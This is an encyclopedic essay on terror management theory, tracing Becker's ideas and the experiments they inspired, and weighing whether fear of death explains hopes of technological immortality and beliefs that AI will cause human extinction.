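# Terror management theory and beliefs about AI apocalypse and technological immortality

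## The theory, its source in Becker, and how it is tested

Terror management theory is a social psychology theory about how people live with the knowledge that they will die. According to the theory, people hold to their culture's beliefs, and try to be good by its standards, partly because this helps them control their fear of death. Three American psychologists, Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski, developed it in the 1980s. They took most of the idea from *The Denial of Death* (1973), a Pulitzer Prize-winning book by the cultural anthropologist Ernest Becker. Researchers have since run hundreds of experiments on the theory. In most of them, they remind some people of death, have others think about something else, and compare what the two groups do next. Some writers now apply the theory to the belief that technology will let people live forever and the belief that artificial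 intelligence will kill everyone.

### Becker's argument

Becker called the fear of death "a mainspring of human activity". His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Humans, like other animals, have a drive to stay alive. Fear is the emotional side of that drive, so some fear of death must be at work all the time.
2. Unlike other animals, humans have a sense of self and can think about the future. They can therefore work out that they will die whatever they do.
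3. Nobody could function with that fear constantly in mind. People repress it, which means they push it out of awareness and keep up a steady effort to hold it there.
4. Self-esteem helps to hold it there. A person's sense of worth consists of symbols (a name, a reputation, a role), and symbols can outlast a body.
5. Society supplies the symbols. Every culture is a "hero system", a set of roles and rules through which people can earn the feeling that they count and that something of them will last.

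The heroism can be modest. Becker's examples include Churchill and the Buddha, but also the coal miner and the peasant who gets a family through a hungry year. It also doesn't have to be religious. He thought a scientific or consumer society served the same purpose as a church, and in that sense he called every society a religion.

A hero system offers immortality in one of two forms. Literal immortality is continued personal existence. Symbolic immortality is living on through children, works, reputation or a group that outlasts oneself. Vail, Kosloff and colleagues (2012), in *Faith and Finitude*, consider the literal kind more potent, since few people become famous and monuments eventually crumble. They define it as a spiritual afterlife, but someone whom medicine kept alive forever, or whose mind kept running on a computer, would also have literal immortality.

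The third step is the hardest to check because someone who says they don't fear death fits Becker's argument as well as someone who says they do. Becker admitted that "you can't lose" if you explain a missing fear by repression, and that this isn't a fair way to argue. He also set out the opposing view, in which children have no idea of death until they are three to five, and some psychiatrists blamed the terror on bad mothering. He still believed the fear was universal, partly because of studies that had looked for hidden anxiety by measuring the electrical response of people's skin.

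Another objection is evolutionary. The psychologist Lee Kirkpatrick, interviewed in *Death Denial* (Parry, 2015, *Chronicle of Higher Education*), argues that if self-awareness had brought crippling terror, natural selection would have removed it long before anyone could invent a consoling religion. Solomon, Greenberg and Pyszczynski answer that the consoling stories arose alongside the awareness, and that groups with the most compelling stories coped best. The experiments can't settle this, because every participant already has a culture.

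Becker also expected life extension to make people more frightened of death and more timid, because a virus or a stupid accident would then rob them of 900 years instead of 90. He disagreed with the writer Alan Harrington, who had proposed that science should abolish death, or at least postpone it so far that the fear would fade. In the same passage, Becker wrote that fear of death "is not the only motive of life", and that people also want to give their lives to higher meanings and to generations not yet born.

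### From a book to a theory

Most academics at the time dismissed Becker as speculative. Solomon, Greenberg and Pyszczynski came across his books in 1980 and thought they could test his ideas. When Solomon presented the theory at a conference in 1984, at least half the audience left before the end, as Greenberg recalled to Parry. The journal *American Psychologist* rejected their paper, and an editor told them that nobody would take the ideas seriously without evidence.

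Greenberg, Pyszczynski and Solomon (1986) published the theory two years later in *The Causes and Consequences of a Need for Self-Esteem*. They asked a narrower question than Becker had, which was why people need to think well of themselves. They reviewed the evidence for this need and then used Becker to explain it. They kept his idea of the terror of death and his view of culture as a shield against it. In their version, the shield consists of faith in a cultural worldview and self-esteem, which is the belief that one is living up to that worldview's standards. The chapter cites three of Becker's books and two by the psychoanalyst Otto Rank, but nothing by Freud or Kierkegaard, on whom Becker had relied heavily.

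Terror management theory left out several other parts of Becker's work. Webb (1998), in *Ernest Becker and the Psychology of World Views*, points to transference, the habit of treating a therapist or a leader as if they had godlike powers. Becker thought it central, but the psychologists had not tested it. They also changed his account of hatred. Becker said that people project their own weakness and mortality onto an enemy and attack it there. The psychologists said instead that nobody can prove a worldview, so faith in it depends on other people agreeing, and the mere existence of people who believe something different weakens that faith. This change was practical because an experimenter can easily vary whether a stranger agrees with a participant. The experiments also leave out Becker's own remedy, a religious faith that reaches beyond any human leader.

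The psychologists did keep Becker's habit of calling worldviews illusions. Webb objects that a belief isn't an illusion just because nobody can prove it beyond doubt, and that people who think carefully can build a worldview that more or less fits the facts. That seems right, and it applies to any belief that someone explains by the fear of death, since such a belief can be both comforting and true.

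### Three hypotheses

Mortality salience means being reminded of one's own death. According to the mortality salience hypothesis, if worldviews and self-esteem protect people from the fear of death, then a reminder of death should make them want more of that protection. They should think better of people and ideas that support their beliefs and worse of those that challenge them, a response that researchers call worldview defence. *Tales from the Crypt* (Solomon, Greenberg and Pyszczynski, 1998) describes a study in which Christian students rated two strangers with similar questionnaire answers, except that one was Christian and the other Jewish. Students who had just thought about television rated the two equally, while those who had thought about their own death rated the Christian higher and the Jewish stranger lower.

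According to the anxiety buffer hypothesis, a threat should cause less anxiety if the protection is strengthened first. Solomon and colleagues gave students a bogus personality report, either flattering or neutral, and then showed half of them seven minutes of film that included an autopsy and an electrocution. Among students with the neutral report, those who saw this film felt more anxious than those who saw a harmless one. There was no such difference among the flattered students. A second study used praise for a test score and the threat of electric shocks, and measured anxiety by skin conductance instead of a questionnaire. Praise again made people calmer. But the shocks were supposed to be only mildly painful, so this result is better evidence that self-esteem calms people in general than that it calms the fear of dying.

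A promise of literal immortality also seems to work as a buffer. Vail and colleagues report experiments in which some participants read a false news story that a Harvard scientist had found evidence of an afterlife in the accounts of people revived after clinical death. A reminder of death did not lead to worldview defence in these participants, but it did in those who had read that such experiences were medically improbable.

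Under the death-thought accessibility hypothesis, weakening a person's protection against thoughts of death should make those thoughts more accessible. Death-thought accessibility is how readily death-related words come to mind. Researchers often measure it by asking people to complete word fragments. Thoughts of death are probably more accessible to someone who completes COFF_ _ as COFFIN rather than COFFEE. In a 2007 study by Jeff Schimel and colleagues, creationists who read an article presenting evolutionary evidence against divine creation completed more fragments as death words than creationists who read a neutral article.

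### Why the defence comes late

Early on, a German psychologist, Randolph Ochsmann, failed to reproduce the basic effect. He had asked people to imagine their own death for twenty minutes, while the Americans had put two short questions among other forms. At around the same time, Pyszczynski found a lump on his neck that a doctor said might be lymphoma. It was a cyst, but he later told Parry he had noticed that he thought about finding the best cancer specialist and not at all about his cultural values.

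The three psychologists concluded that people deal with conscious and unconscious thoughts of death in different ways, a view known as the dual-process account. Right after a reminder of death, people push the thought away, either by suppressing it or by reasoning that death is a long way off. For example, students who heard that emotional people live longer described themselves as more emotional. At this stage death-related words come to mind no more readily than usual, and there is no worldview defence. A few minutes later, once people have been distracted, the suppression relaxes and death-related words come to mind more readily, even though people aren't consciously thinking about death. Worldview defence then appears, and those words become less accessible again.

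Solomon and colleagues describe several experiments that fit this sequence. In one, people answered the death questions and then spent three minutes on a word search. Those who searched for television words showed worldview defence, but those who searched for words like "skull" did not, presumably because death was still on their minds. In another, people held an eleven-digit number in memory, leaving little attention for suppressing thoughts, and the death words and worldview defence both appeared immediately. In a third, the word "death" flashed for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for anyone to report seeing it, and both effects again appeared immediately.

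Solomon and colleagues took all this as support for Freud's picture of repression. Webb disagrees, arguing that an unseen word can prompt related words without an unconscious mind reshaping a repressed fear, and that the theory needs only a fear that people keep out of awareness. It is also awkward that the account grew out of a failed replication and that researchers can readily explain the next one by saying the reminder was too strong or the delay too short.

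### The standard experiment, and the judges

A typical experiment begins with a cover story, usually that the study is about personality. Among some filler questionnaires, half the participants answer two questions about death. One asks them to describe "the emotions that the thought of your own death arouses in you", and the other asks what they think will happen to them as they die and once they are dead. The rest answer parallel questions on a control topic, often dental pain, so that any difference between the groups comes from thinking about death and not just from thinking about something unpleasant. Participants then spend a few minutes on a distraction task, such as a mood questionnaire, a word search or a dull passage from a novel. Finally, the researchers measure an outcome, for instance how much participants like someone who criticises their country, or how harshly they would punish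 an offender.

The first published test used a slightly rougher version of this procedure. In *Evidence For Terror Management Theory*, Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues (1989) gave packets of forms to 24 municipal court judges and got 22 back. The judges had to set bond, the sum a defendant pays to stay out of jail before trial, for a woman charged with prostitution. The case papers were almost identical to the ones they saw at work. Half the packets contained the two death questions. The others had nothing in their place, so there was no control topic. A mood checklist followed, to see whether the questions had upset anyone. The answers showed no sign that they had, and the checklist in effect served as the distraction task.

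Judges who had written about death set an average bond of $455. The others set $50.

Researchers usually express such a gap as an effect size (d or g), the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. The paper gives no effect size for the judges, but it reports an F statistic of 4.70. If the two groups were equally large, d = 2√(F/N) = 2√(4.70/22), or about 0.9. That is a large effect, but with so few judges the 95% confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 1.8. The same figures imply a standard deviation of around $440 within the groups. A bond can't be negative and the control judges averaged only $50, so most of that spread must have come from the judges who answered the death questions. A few very high bonds may account for much of the gap.

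Rosenblatt and colleagues did not rest their case on the judges alone. They ran five more experiments with students:

- Reminders of death raised the bond from $78 to $414 among students who disapproved of prostitution, and made no reliable difference among those who were more relaxed about it ($118 and $146). This is what the theory requires, since only the first group had a belief to defend.
- Reminders also raised the reward that students recommended for a woman who had reported a violent mugger to the police, from $1,112 to $3,476. A bad mood would hardly make people more generous.
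- When some students wrote about eating instead of death, they set a bond of $220, against $474 after the death questions.

The samples were small here too, between 32 and 83 students. None of this work was preregistered. Preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting or examining the data, became common in psychology only in the 2010s. Researchers now dispute whether reminders of death reliably have these effects.

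### Two claims about technology and AI

Terror management theorists considered technology before the current wave of AI. Vail and colleagues list new medicines, genetic manipulation and the freezing of bodies, alongside churches and superhero films, as sources of hope for overcoming death.

People who take that hope seriously are often transhumanists, who believe that people should use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. One route would be indefinite life extension, medical technology that would postpone death from ageing without a fixed limit. Another is mind uploading, the hypothetical copying or transfer of a person's mind into a computer. Some expect both to arrive with the singularity, a predicted point after which machines more intelligent than humans transform the world. Others expect such machines to cause a catastrophe. AI extinction fear is the belief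 or worry that advanced AI will kill all or nearly all people.

The first claim to examine is that death anxiety leads people to believe in uploading or endless life, because technology offers literal immortality to those who no longer expect an afterlife. The second is that death anxiety also makes people fear AI. On this view, they really dread their own death, or the loss of everything that might have outlived them, since extinction would leave no children, readers or country to carry anything on.

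## Are hopes of technological immortality a defence against death?

### The case for calling it a religion

Writers who see transhumanism as a way of coping with death usually start with statements by its best-known believers. Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur who spends millions of dollars on staying young, answered "False" when a *Wired* interviewer asked him whether it was true or false that he would die one day. The New Republic's *The One Percent’s Fear of Death Is Wreaking Havoc on the World* presents him as an illustration of Becker's thesis. The futurist Ray Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that humans and their computers would be able "to change the nature of mortality". He has since predicted that the singularity, when people will merge with the machines they have made, will come in 2045.

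The philosopher Thomas Metzinger quotes Kurzweil as an example of "mortality denial". In *Silicon Valley is selling an ancient dream of immortality* (2017), he argues that people know they will die but feel that it must never happen. He says organised religion dealt with this conflict by denying death outright, while other people found relief in belonging to a nation or making something that would outlast them. He calls transhumanism the latest response to this conflict, a "new religion that does without God and churches", and also a way of marketing technology.

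Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, gives more of the detail. Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, describes an engineer who registered a church for the worship of AI with the US tax authorities. He also describes Roko's basilisk, a hypothetical future AI that would torture everyone who had failed to help create it, which works much like hell. And he mentions that Kurzweil takes hundreds of pills and supplements a day so as not to die just before the machines arrive. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci was writing about the appeal of "apocalyptic AI" by 2010. Psychologists have since drawn on his work for the idea that mind uploading is a secular version of immortality, among them Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*

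These resemblances don't prove much, since a hospital also has rituals, authorities and a promise to keep people alive. A better argument from terror management theory concerns who should find the promise attractive. People who don't expect an afterlife have only symbolic immortality, which terror management theorists consider weaker than the literal immortality that believers expect. A literal immortality that fits a scientific view of the world should therefore appeal most to people without religion, and more so when they have death on their minds. Kurzweil's date of 2045 also fits, because he was born in 1948 and would be 97 by then, about as old as he could hope to live.

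This explanation has some difficulties. Epstein himself interviewed Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, who said of the resurrection of the dead and the singularity that "they're the same thing", so the hope isn't confined to people who don't believe in an afterlife. It's also a rather poor comfort, because indefinite life extension wouldn't help someone who died in a car crash tomorrow, while heaven would still be open to them. And Becker thought people coped with death by keeping it out of awareness, which must be hard for someone who takes hundreds of pills a day to avoid dying.

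Solomon himself takes a broader view. In *Sheldon Solomon*, an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he calls the awareness of death the "primary motivational impetus for almost everything that people do". If he is right, the fear of death motivates transhumanism, but also having children, writing books and objecting to transhumanism. The claim is interesting only if this fear has a more specific effect on transhumanist beliefs, which a few experiments have looked for.

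### Experiments with the promise of a longer life

In *Mortality salience, religiosity, and indefinite life extension* (2017), Pyszczynski, Greenberg and colleagues tested whether medical hopes of immortality could compete with religious ones. They reminded some participants of death and gave some an essay arguing that indefinite life extension was plausible. Among participants who weren't very religious, either the reminder or the essay increased support for life extension and reduced belief in an afterlife. These two changes were correlated, so people may have been substituting one hope of immortality for the other.

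This is what the argument above predicts. But thinking about your own death would naturally make you keener on medical research that might prevent it. The fall in afterlife belief is harder to explain that way, because a frightened person who wanted only comfort might be expected to accept any belief that provided it. Terror management theorists can say that people defend the worldview they already have, and for less religious people that is a secular one.

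Vail, Soenke and colleagues (2020), in *Natural, But Not Supernatural, Literal Immortality Affirmation Attenuates Mortality Salience Effects*, studied only atheists. The researchers wanted to know whether supposed evidence for an afterlife, which had prevented worldview defence in earlier experiments, would also do so in people who don't believe in one. They reanalysed older data, got an ambiguous answer, and ran two new experiments:

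- In the first, 382 atheists read a text that either confirmed or disconfirmed an afterlife. They then answered questions about death or a control topic, and had an opportunity to defend their secular worldview.
- In the second, 360 atheists went through the same steps, but the texts supported either an afterlife or medical indefinite life extension.

Reminders of death increased worldview defence among people who had read about an afterlife, but not among those who had read about life extension. This is probably the best evidence that the promise of a longer life can serve atheists as a defence against death, as the promise of heaven does for believers. The samples are much larger than in the early studies (the second experiment has about 90 people in each of its four groups), and the outcome measured, defence of secular values, has no practical connection with living longer. However, the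 second experiment compared life extension only with an afterlife, not with a neutral text.

However, Peter Helm and colleagues reported in 2022 that the possibility of indefinite life extension made people harsher towards those who break social rules. Reminders of death had a similar effect on the judges who set bond, so the promise of a longer life seems to have acted more like a threat than a comfort here. Becker would have expected this, since he thought that people who could live for 900 years would be more afraid of dying.

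### Reading a small experiment closely

*Afterlife Beliefs, Life Extension and Gender* (Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of whether the promise of life extension reduces thoughts of death. In 2013, 110 American undergraduates (76 women and 34 men) answered the two standard questions about their own death. After a delay, each read one of three articles. One described how rejuvenation therapies might let people then under 30 live to 1,000, another presented evidence for consciousness after death, and the third was about teleportation. The students then completed twenty word fragments, six of which could be completed as death-related words.

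The researchers expected both immortality articles to reduce the number of death words. They expected life extension to work best for men and for less religious students. These are the average numbers of death words, out of six:

| Article | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Life extension | 1.58 | 2.36 |
| Afterlife | 2.65 | 1.97 |
| Teleportation (neutral) | 2.13 | 2.13 |

The article made no reliable difference overall, but its effects differed between men and women (p = .011). According to the abstract, reading about life extension significantly reduced death-thought accessibility among men "compared to the control condition".

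That isn't what the numbers show, if the control is the neutral article. Men who read about life extension produced reliably fewer death words than men who read about an afterlife (p = .006), but not than men who read about teleportation (p = .206). The published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval for this second difference that runs from about 1.4 fewer death words to 0.3 more. So the life-extension article may have helped a lot, or not at all. (The methods section does at one point call the afterlife article the control, which may be where the abstract's wording comes from.)

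The comparison that did reach significance, between the two immortality articles, is hard to interpret. The difference was 1.07 words. About half of it came from the life-extension article lowering the count relative to the teleportation article, and the other half came from the afterlife article raising it. The theory doesn't predict that increase, which may simply have occurred because an article about what happens after death made readers think of death-related words.

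There are other reasons for caution:

- Thirty-four men across three articles is about eleven men per article.
- Everyone had the reminder of death, so the experiment can't show whether the article counteracted the reminder or would have had the same effect without it.
- The researchers tested several measures of religiosity as well as gender, and only gender mattered. They hadn't preregistered the study, so a reader can't tell how firmly they had predicted this result in advance.

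If life extension replaces an afterlife, less religious students should have benefited most, but the study found no effect of religiosity. The researchers say their sample was too small to rule one out. The evidence that men and women differ in how much they *support* life extension is much stronger. Across four studies with 5,000 students, *Women Want the Heavens, Men Want the Earth* (Lifshin, Helm and colleagues, 2019) found that men supported it more and women believed more in an afterlife. But religiosity explained only part of the gap in support, so something other than a lack of belief in an afterlife must also draw men to life extension.

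### Surveys on uploading and cryonics

Researchers have surveyed people about mind uploading but have not run comparable experiments. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge a scientist in a short story. He takes tiny machines into his body, and they replace his brain cells one by one and copy each cell's function to a computer. His body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rated his conduct on nine items, with scores from 1 (condemnation) to 7 (approval).

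In one of these studies, 221 visitors to a Finnish public library also completed a death anxiety scale. The researchers had expected anxious people to approve less, presumably because the scientist's body dies. Instead, each extra point of anxiety on a seven-point scale went with 0.15 points more approval. This association was small, and once the researchers accounted for how easily people feel disgust, it fell to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant. Interest in science fiction was more than twice as strongly associated with approval as death anxiety was.

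Laakasuo and colleagues concluded that people see uploading as a way of extending life rather than a way of dying. They relied partly on another result, that people who condemn suicide approved of uploading more. However, they describe high scores on their suicide scale as *approval* of suicide. If that description is correct, people who accept suicide approved of uploading more.

The 2023 survey gave almost the same story to 1,007 people online, nearly two thirds of them atheists or agnostics. Average approval was 4.58 among people who were sure there is no afterlife, 4.21 among the uncertain and 3.91 among those who believed in one. This order fits the theory, though even the believers' average was close to the middle of the scale. People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also approved less, whatever they believed about an afterlife. Laakasuo and colleagues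 suggest that such people may already feel they have symbolic immortality and so don't need the technological kind.

The analysis was exploratory, and the survey measured moral approval instead of desire. The researchers point out that these are different, since people with good eyesight don't need glasses but don't condemn those who wear them. If believers in an afterlife simply didn't need uploading, they should have been indifferent to it. Their lower approval suggests a moral objection, for example that only God may decide when a life ends. If so, the result reflects religious objections to uploading and reveals little about what atheists gain from the idea.

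Cryonics is the freezing of people who have just died in the hope that future medicine can revive them. People can sign up for it, which makes it a more useful test than a science fiction story. Surveys disagree about whether people who fear death more are more drawn to it. Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra (2021), in *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users’ sentiments towards cryopreservation*, analysed 1,478 responses and found almost no correlation between being frightened by death and finding cryonics exciting (0.03). Excitement was more strongly correlated with wanting to see the future (0.16) and wanting a much longer life (0.22). Rodrigues dos Santos, Montazeri and colleagues (2026), in *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation*, surveyed 249 people and found a weak link between fear and openness to the procedure (0.21, p = .039), although they later describe the same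 link as non-significant. *The Interactive Factors Contributing to Fear of Death* also reports more fear among people who favour cryonics. The US and Swiss researchers work for cryonics organisations, which might prefer results that show little fear among their customers.

It isn't clear which result would count against the theory. Fear of death is supposed to lead people to a comforting belief, which is then supposed to reduce the fear. Believers could therefore be more afraid than other people, less afraid or about the same, depending on which effect is larger. Research on religion has the same problem. A recent review cited by Laakasuo and colleagues found little or no association between religion and death anxiety.

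These surveys also contain very few committed transhumanists. In the US sample, 20% said they were interested in signing up for cryonics and 6% said they intended to be frozen, but four fifths of that 6% had taken no steps to arrange it. Only about 3,100 living people have made the legal and financial arrangements for cryonics. A correlation in the general public can show that anxious people find a story about uploading slightly more acceptable, but it doesn't explain why Kurzweil believes in uploading or why someone joined a transhumanist group. Such people may have come to the belief through an argument, a friend or science fiction. To find out, researchers would have to run the experiments on committed transhumanists or follow people from before they adopted the belief, and none of the studies described here did either.

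### The reply that acceptance is the defence

Transhumanists argue that people who accept death are the ones psychologically protecting themselves from it. Aubrey de Grey, a biogerontologist who thinks medicine can defeat ageing, calls this the "pro-aging trance". He set it out in *Old People Are People Too* (Cato Unbound, 2007).

De Grey argues that nobody hesitates to call cancer or heart disease undesirable, yet many people hesitate over ageing, which is a cause of both. Until recently, almost all experts thought that ageing was far too complex to postpone by much. De Grey thinks it makes sense, and is psychologically excusable, for people who can't avoid something terrible to persuade themselves that it's for the best and stop thinking about it. But he thinks that medicine could now defeat ageing if people tried hard enough, so inaction leads to deaths, and he calls it "ethically inexcusable"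 to go on defending ageing.

Fight Aging!'s *Embrace Your Eminently Sensible Fear of Death* (2013) argues that the fear of death is useful because it makes people look before they cross the road, but that they have to suppress it much of the time. Talk of radical life extension disrupts this suppression by reminding them that they are going to die and that the prospect terrifies them. This would explain why some people react to the idea with horror and not just doubt.

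The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar case in a story, "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005). A dragon eats thousands of people every day and nobody can kill it. People learn to deliver the victims efficiently, and wise men explain that the dragon is part of the natural order. When engineers propose a weapon that might work, they first have to overcome the reasons people have invented for leaving the dragon alone.

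This is very close to terror management theory with the roles reversed. "Death is natural" is the comforting worldview, and the transhumanist threatens it. De Grey thinks his critics keep up this defence in arguments by refusing to discuss whether defeating ageing is feasible, because they are sure it's undesirable, or whether it's desirable, because they are sure it's infeasible.

The US cryonics survey provides some evidence of this pattern. People who agreed with statements such as "death is natural and should not be avoided" also tended to think that cryonics wouldn't work (a correlation of 0.23). But one of the statements was that science will never be able to change the inevitability of death, so part of the correlation comes from overlap between the questions. The 2017 experiment also fits de Grey's argument, since reading an essay that argued life extension was plausible increased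 support for life extension among less religious people. However, the essay may simply have persuaded them.

De Grey's explanation has the same weakness as the one he is answering. Many people have doubts about life extension for reasons unrelated to comfort, such as its effect on inequality or the poor record of anti-ageing medicine. He grants that some objections to a modest and expensive extension of life are reasonable, but he treats nearly every objection to defeating ageing as an excuse. When he attributes disagreement to a trance, those who disagree can do little to show otherwise.

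### Telling the two apart

Most of the existing experiments can't distinguish a defence against death from an ordinary wish to live. Good news about a danger calms people. Pyszczynski was presumably relieved to learn that the lump on his neck was a cyst, but that doesn't make his belief in the diagnosis religious. An article about life extension is also good news for anyone who finds it credible. Atheists find it more credible than an article about heaven, so it should calm them more whether they are defending themselves against death or simply want to live.

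The method researchers used with creationists, challenging the belief and then counting death-related words, won't work well for hopes of technological immortality. An article arguing that life extension is impossible would remind readers that they are going to die, even if the belief had not been protecting them.

Other tests would be more informative. One is to measure how soon support for life extension rises after a reminder of death. Under the dual-process account, people respond to conscious thoughts of death in practical ways, and worldview defence appears only after a distraction. An immediate rise would therefore look like a practical response, similar to booking a check-up, while a rise only after the distraction would look more like worldview defence. Researchers could also test whether reminders of death make transhumanists rate a critic lower on traits unrelated to survival,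 such as being a good colleague. The same test would work on people who call death natural. If de Grey is right, a reminder of death should make them more hostile to someone who wants to cure ageing.

People who fear death have an obvious reason to want cryonics to work, but their fear is no reason to think that it will. If belief in cryonics is a defence against death, fear of death should increase both the wish and the expectation. Rodrigues dos Santos and colleagues asked about both, and found no significant correlation between fear of death and thinking that cryonics has a good chance of working. The study had 249 participants and one question about fear, so this is only weak evidence in the transhumanists' favour.

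The wish for technological immortality probably doesn't need a special explanation. Terror management theory assumes that people have a drive to stay alive, so wanting to stay alive can hardly count as a symptom. People who enjoy their lives have a reason to want more of them, and they may want the same for their parents and children. De Grey says his motive is mainly humanitarian, because his work could add only a little to his own life expectancy but might save an enormous number of other people. Outsiders can't check that, but it's an ordinary motive for a medical researcher.

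People's confidence may need explaining. Johnson's "False" is a very bold prediction, not just a wish to live for centuries, since everyone born before the twentieth century has died or soon will. Researchers could check for wishful thinking by asking people of different ages when they expect medicine to defeat ageing. If 30-year-olds and 70-year-olds each tend to name a date just within their own lifetimes, their hopes are probably affecting their forecasts.

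## Does the fear of death explain the fear of AI extinction?

Fear of death gives people an obvious reason to hope for a cure for ageing. It's less obvious why it would lead them to believe that AI is going to kill everyone, which is a much worse prospect than dying of old age. Anyone who attributes the fear of AI extinction to the fear of death therefore has to explain what people gain from believing it.

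### What a frightened person might gain

One answer is that people find a shared danger easier to face than their own death. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, an online forum where people have argued about AI risk for about two decades, credits this idea to the writer's father. He had heard warnings about unbreathable air, overpopulation and the end of the Mayan calendar, and he thought they all had the same source. Like Becker, he believed that people suppress the thought of their own death. The hidden fear then affects how they see the world, and they turn plausible concerns into the end of everything. The writer is unsure whether mortality explains all of this, and suggests that distress from infancy might have the same effect. The writer also accepts that the danger from AI is real, but describes people on LessWrong as seeming "excited and transfixed by the horror".

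In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) compares predictions of AI doom with Jewish and Christian prophecy. Both begin with a flawed world and a warning, continue with trials and a threat to humanity's survival, and end with a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, the rescuer is the researcher who works out how to make a superintelligent machine share human values. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties".

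The role of rescuer may be the more attractive part of this story. According to The New Republic, Becker thought that because people can't live forever, they put their energy into a cause that will outlast them. Few causes are bigger than saving humanity, and someone who helped prevent extinction would have mattered to everyone born afterwards. If the AI then cured ageing, they might also become literally immortal.

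Terror management theory supports the claim about heroism much better than the claim about projection. Solomon, Greenberg and Pyszczynski dropped Becker's idea that people project their mortality onto an enemy, so their experiments don't test what the father said. The heroic role fits the theory, but only for people who think they can help, not for those who believe humanity is almost certainly doomed and can only "die with dignity", a view the LessWrong post also mentions.

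The same post describes people asking whether it's ethical to have children now. Children are one of the main forms of symbolic immortality, so it would be strange for a defence against death to lead people to give them up. University of Oxford's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) makes a related point about climate scientists. Some people seem to enjoy predictions of climate breakdown, much as others enjoyed the Mayan prophecy, but the scientists who make the predictions are anxious about them, and some decide not to have children. This suggests that the scientists are sincere, but it doesn't show how they came to their beliefs, and apocalyptic cults have had sincere members too.

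### The opposite prediction

Terror management theory also gives a reason to expect that secular people will *resist* the idea of human extinction. Without an afterlife, they have only symbolic immortality, which lasts only as long as there are people to carry it on. A prediction of extinction threatens this defense against the fear of death. People who expect their souls to survive have less to lose, so they should find the prediction easier to accept.

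Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, in *It’s the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, tested this in five studies. Participants thought the research was about personality and how people evaluate scientific articles. They had answered questions about their religion weeks earlier, so that they wouldn't connect the two. One of the articles predicted the end of humanity. Levesque (2016), in a news report for PsyPost, describes what happened:

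- In the first study, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul resisted the article less than people who didn't. The second study, with 81 people, found the same. Both groups accepted an unrelated scientific article about equally, so the believers weren't simply readier to agree with whatever they read.
- In the third study, with 80 people, some participants first answered questions that made them think about symbolic immortality. Soul believers who had done this agreed with the article less than soul believers who hadn't.
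- The fourth study, with 144 people, compared those questions with a reminder of death and with questions about dental pain. Soul believers agreed with the article less after thinking about symbolic immortality than after either of the others.
- The fifth study, with 74 people, moved the end of the world to between 50 and 200 years away. Soul believers were still more accepting, and thinking about symbolic immortality still made them less so.

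The researchers chose the longer period in the last study so that the disaster wouldn't kill participants' friends, children or even grandchildren. If that worked, participants were resisting the loss of something less personal than their family. But a student's grandchildren could easily be alive in 50 years.

The studies are small, and the difference between believers and non-believers could have other causes. For example, many religious people already expect the world to end. The effect of the symbolic immortality questions is better evidence, because the researchers controlled who answered them. Even so, it doesn't show that fear of death is involved, because people generally resist bad news more when they have more to lose. The fourth study included a standard reminder of death, but the effect the researchers emphasise came from thinking about symbolic immortality.

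If Lifshin and colleagues are right, secular people who expect AI to cause extinction had a strong motive to reject that belief. Something must have outweighed the motive, and it may have been the arguments for the belief. Those arguments could still be bad, but the motive to reject them makes it harder to defend the claim that such people believe in extinction because it comforts them.

A terror management theorist could reply that most of these people think extinction will happen unless somebody prevents it, so symbolic immortality is still possible for them and they can help to save it. This seems to me the best version of the case, and it can be tested. If it's right, reminders of death should make people more inclined to believe in a catastrophe they could help prevent, and less inclined to believe in one nobody can stop.

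### Reminders of death and religious prophecy

In *Death and end times*, Routledge, Abeyta and Roylance (2018) tested whether reminders of death change apocalyptic beliefs, though the beliefs came from religious prophecy. The reminders increased belief in the apocalypse among people higher in religious fundamentalism and reduced it among those lower in fundamentalism.

This looks like worldview defence, with each group moving further towards what it already thought. Prophecy also promises salvation to the faithful, so a fundamentalist who thinks about death has a reason to welcome its fulfilment. AI extinction comes with no such promise. The less fundamentalist participants may have been rejecting religion rather than the end of the world, in which case the result is weak evidence of how they would respond to a warning from a computer scientist.

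The theory's prediction for secular people depends on how much the belief in AI extinction matters to them. For most, it is just an alarming idea in the news, and a reminder of death should make them less willing to accept it. For someone whose job, friends and self-respect all depend on preventing an AI catastrophe, the belief is part of their worldview, and a reminder should strengthen it. Researchers would have to say in advance which people belong in which group, because otherwise they could explain either result. Worldview defence also can't explain how the second kind of person came to the belief, since people can only defend a worldview they already have.

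### Studies that involve AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether reminders of death change people's belief in human extinction from AI, though a few studies come close.

The largest study, *End of world beliefs are common* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026), is a preregistered survey of 1,409 Americans. Participants said how soon they thought the world would end, whether humans or God would cause it, how much control they had over it and whether it would be a good thing. They then read about one of five kinds of global risk, including technological risks such as unregulated AI. Nearly a third expected the world to end in their lifetime, but Matthew Billet told DW in *American apocalypse* (2026) that people meant very different things by this, from human extinction to a change for the better.

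In *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, Petrova (2026) reports that people who thought the end was near rated the risk they had read about as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures against it, such as martial law. This held after the researchers controlled for neuroticism and conspiratorial thinking, so general anxiety doesn't fully explain it.

That would fit the father's theory, if a general sense of doom makes each particular danger look worse. But worry about AI could also produce the sense of doom, because someone with good reasons to worry about AI would naturally say the end is near. Nonreligious people thought the end was further off than religious people did. Lifshin and colleagues would expect this, though it may only be because nonreligious people don't believe in prophecies.

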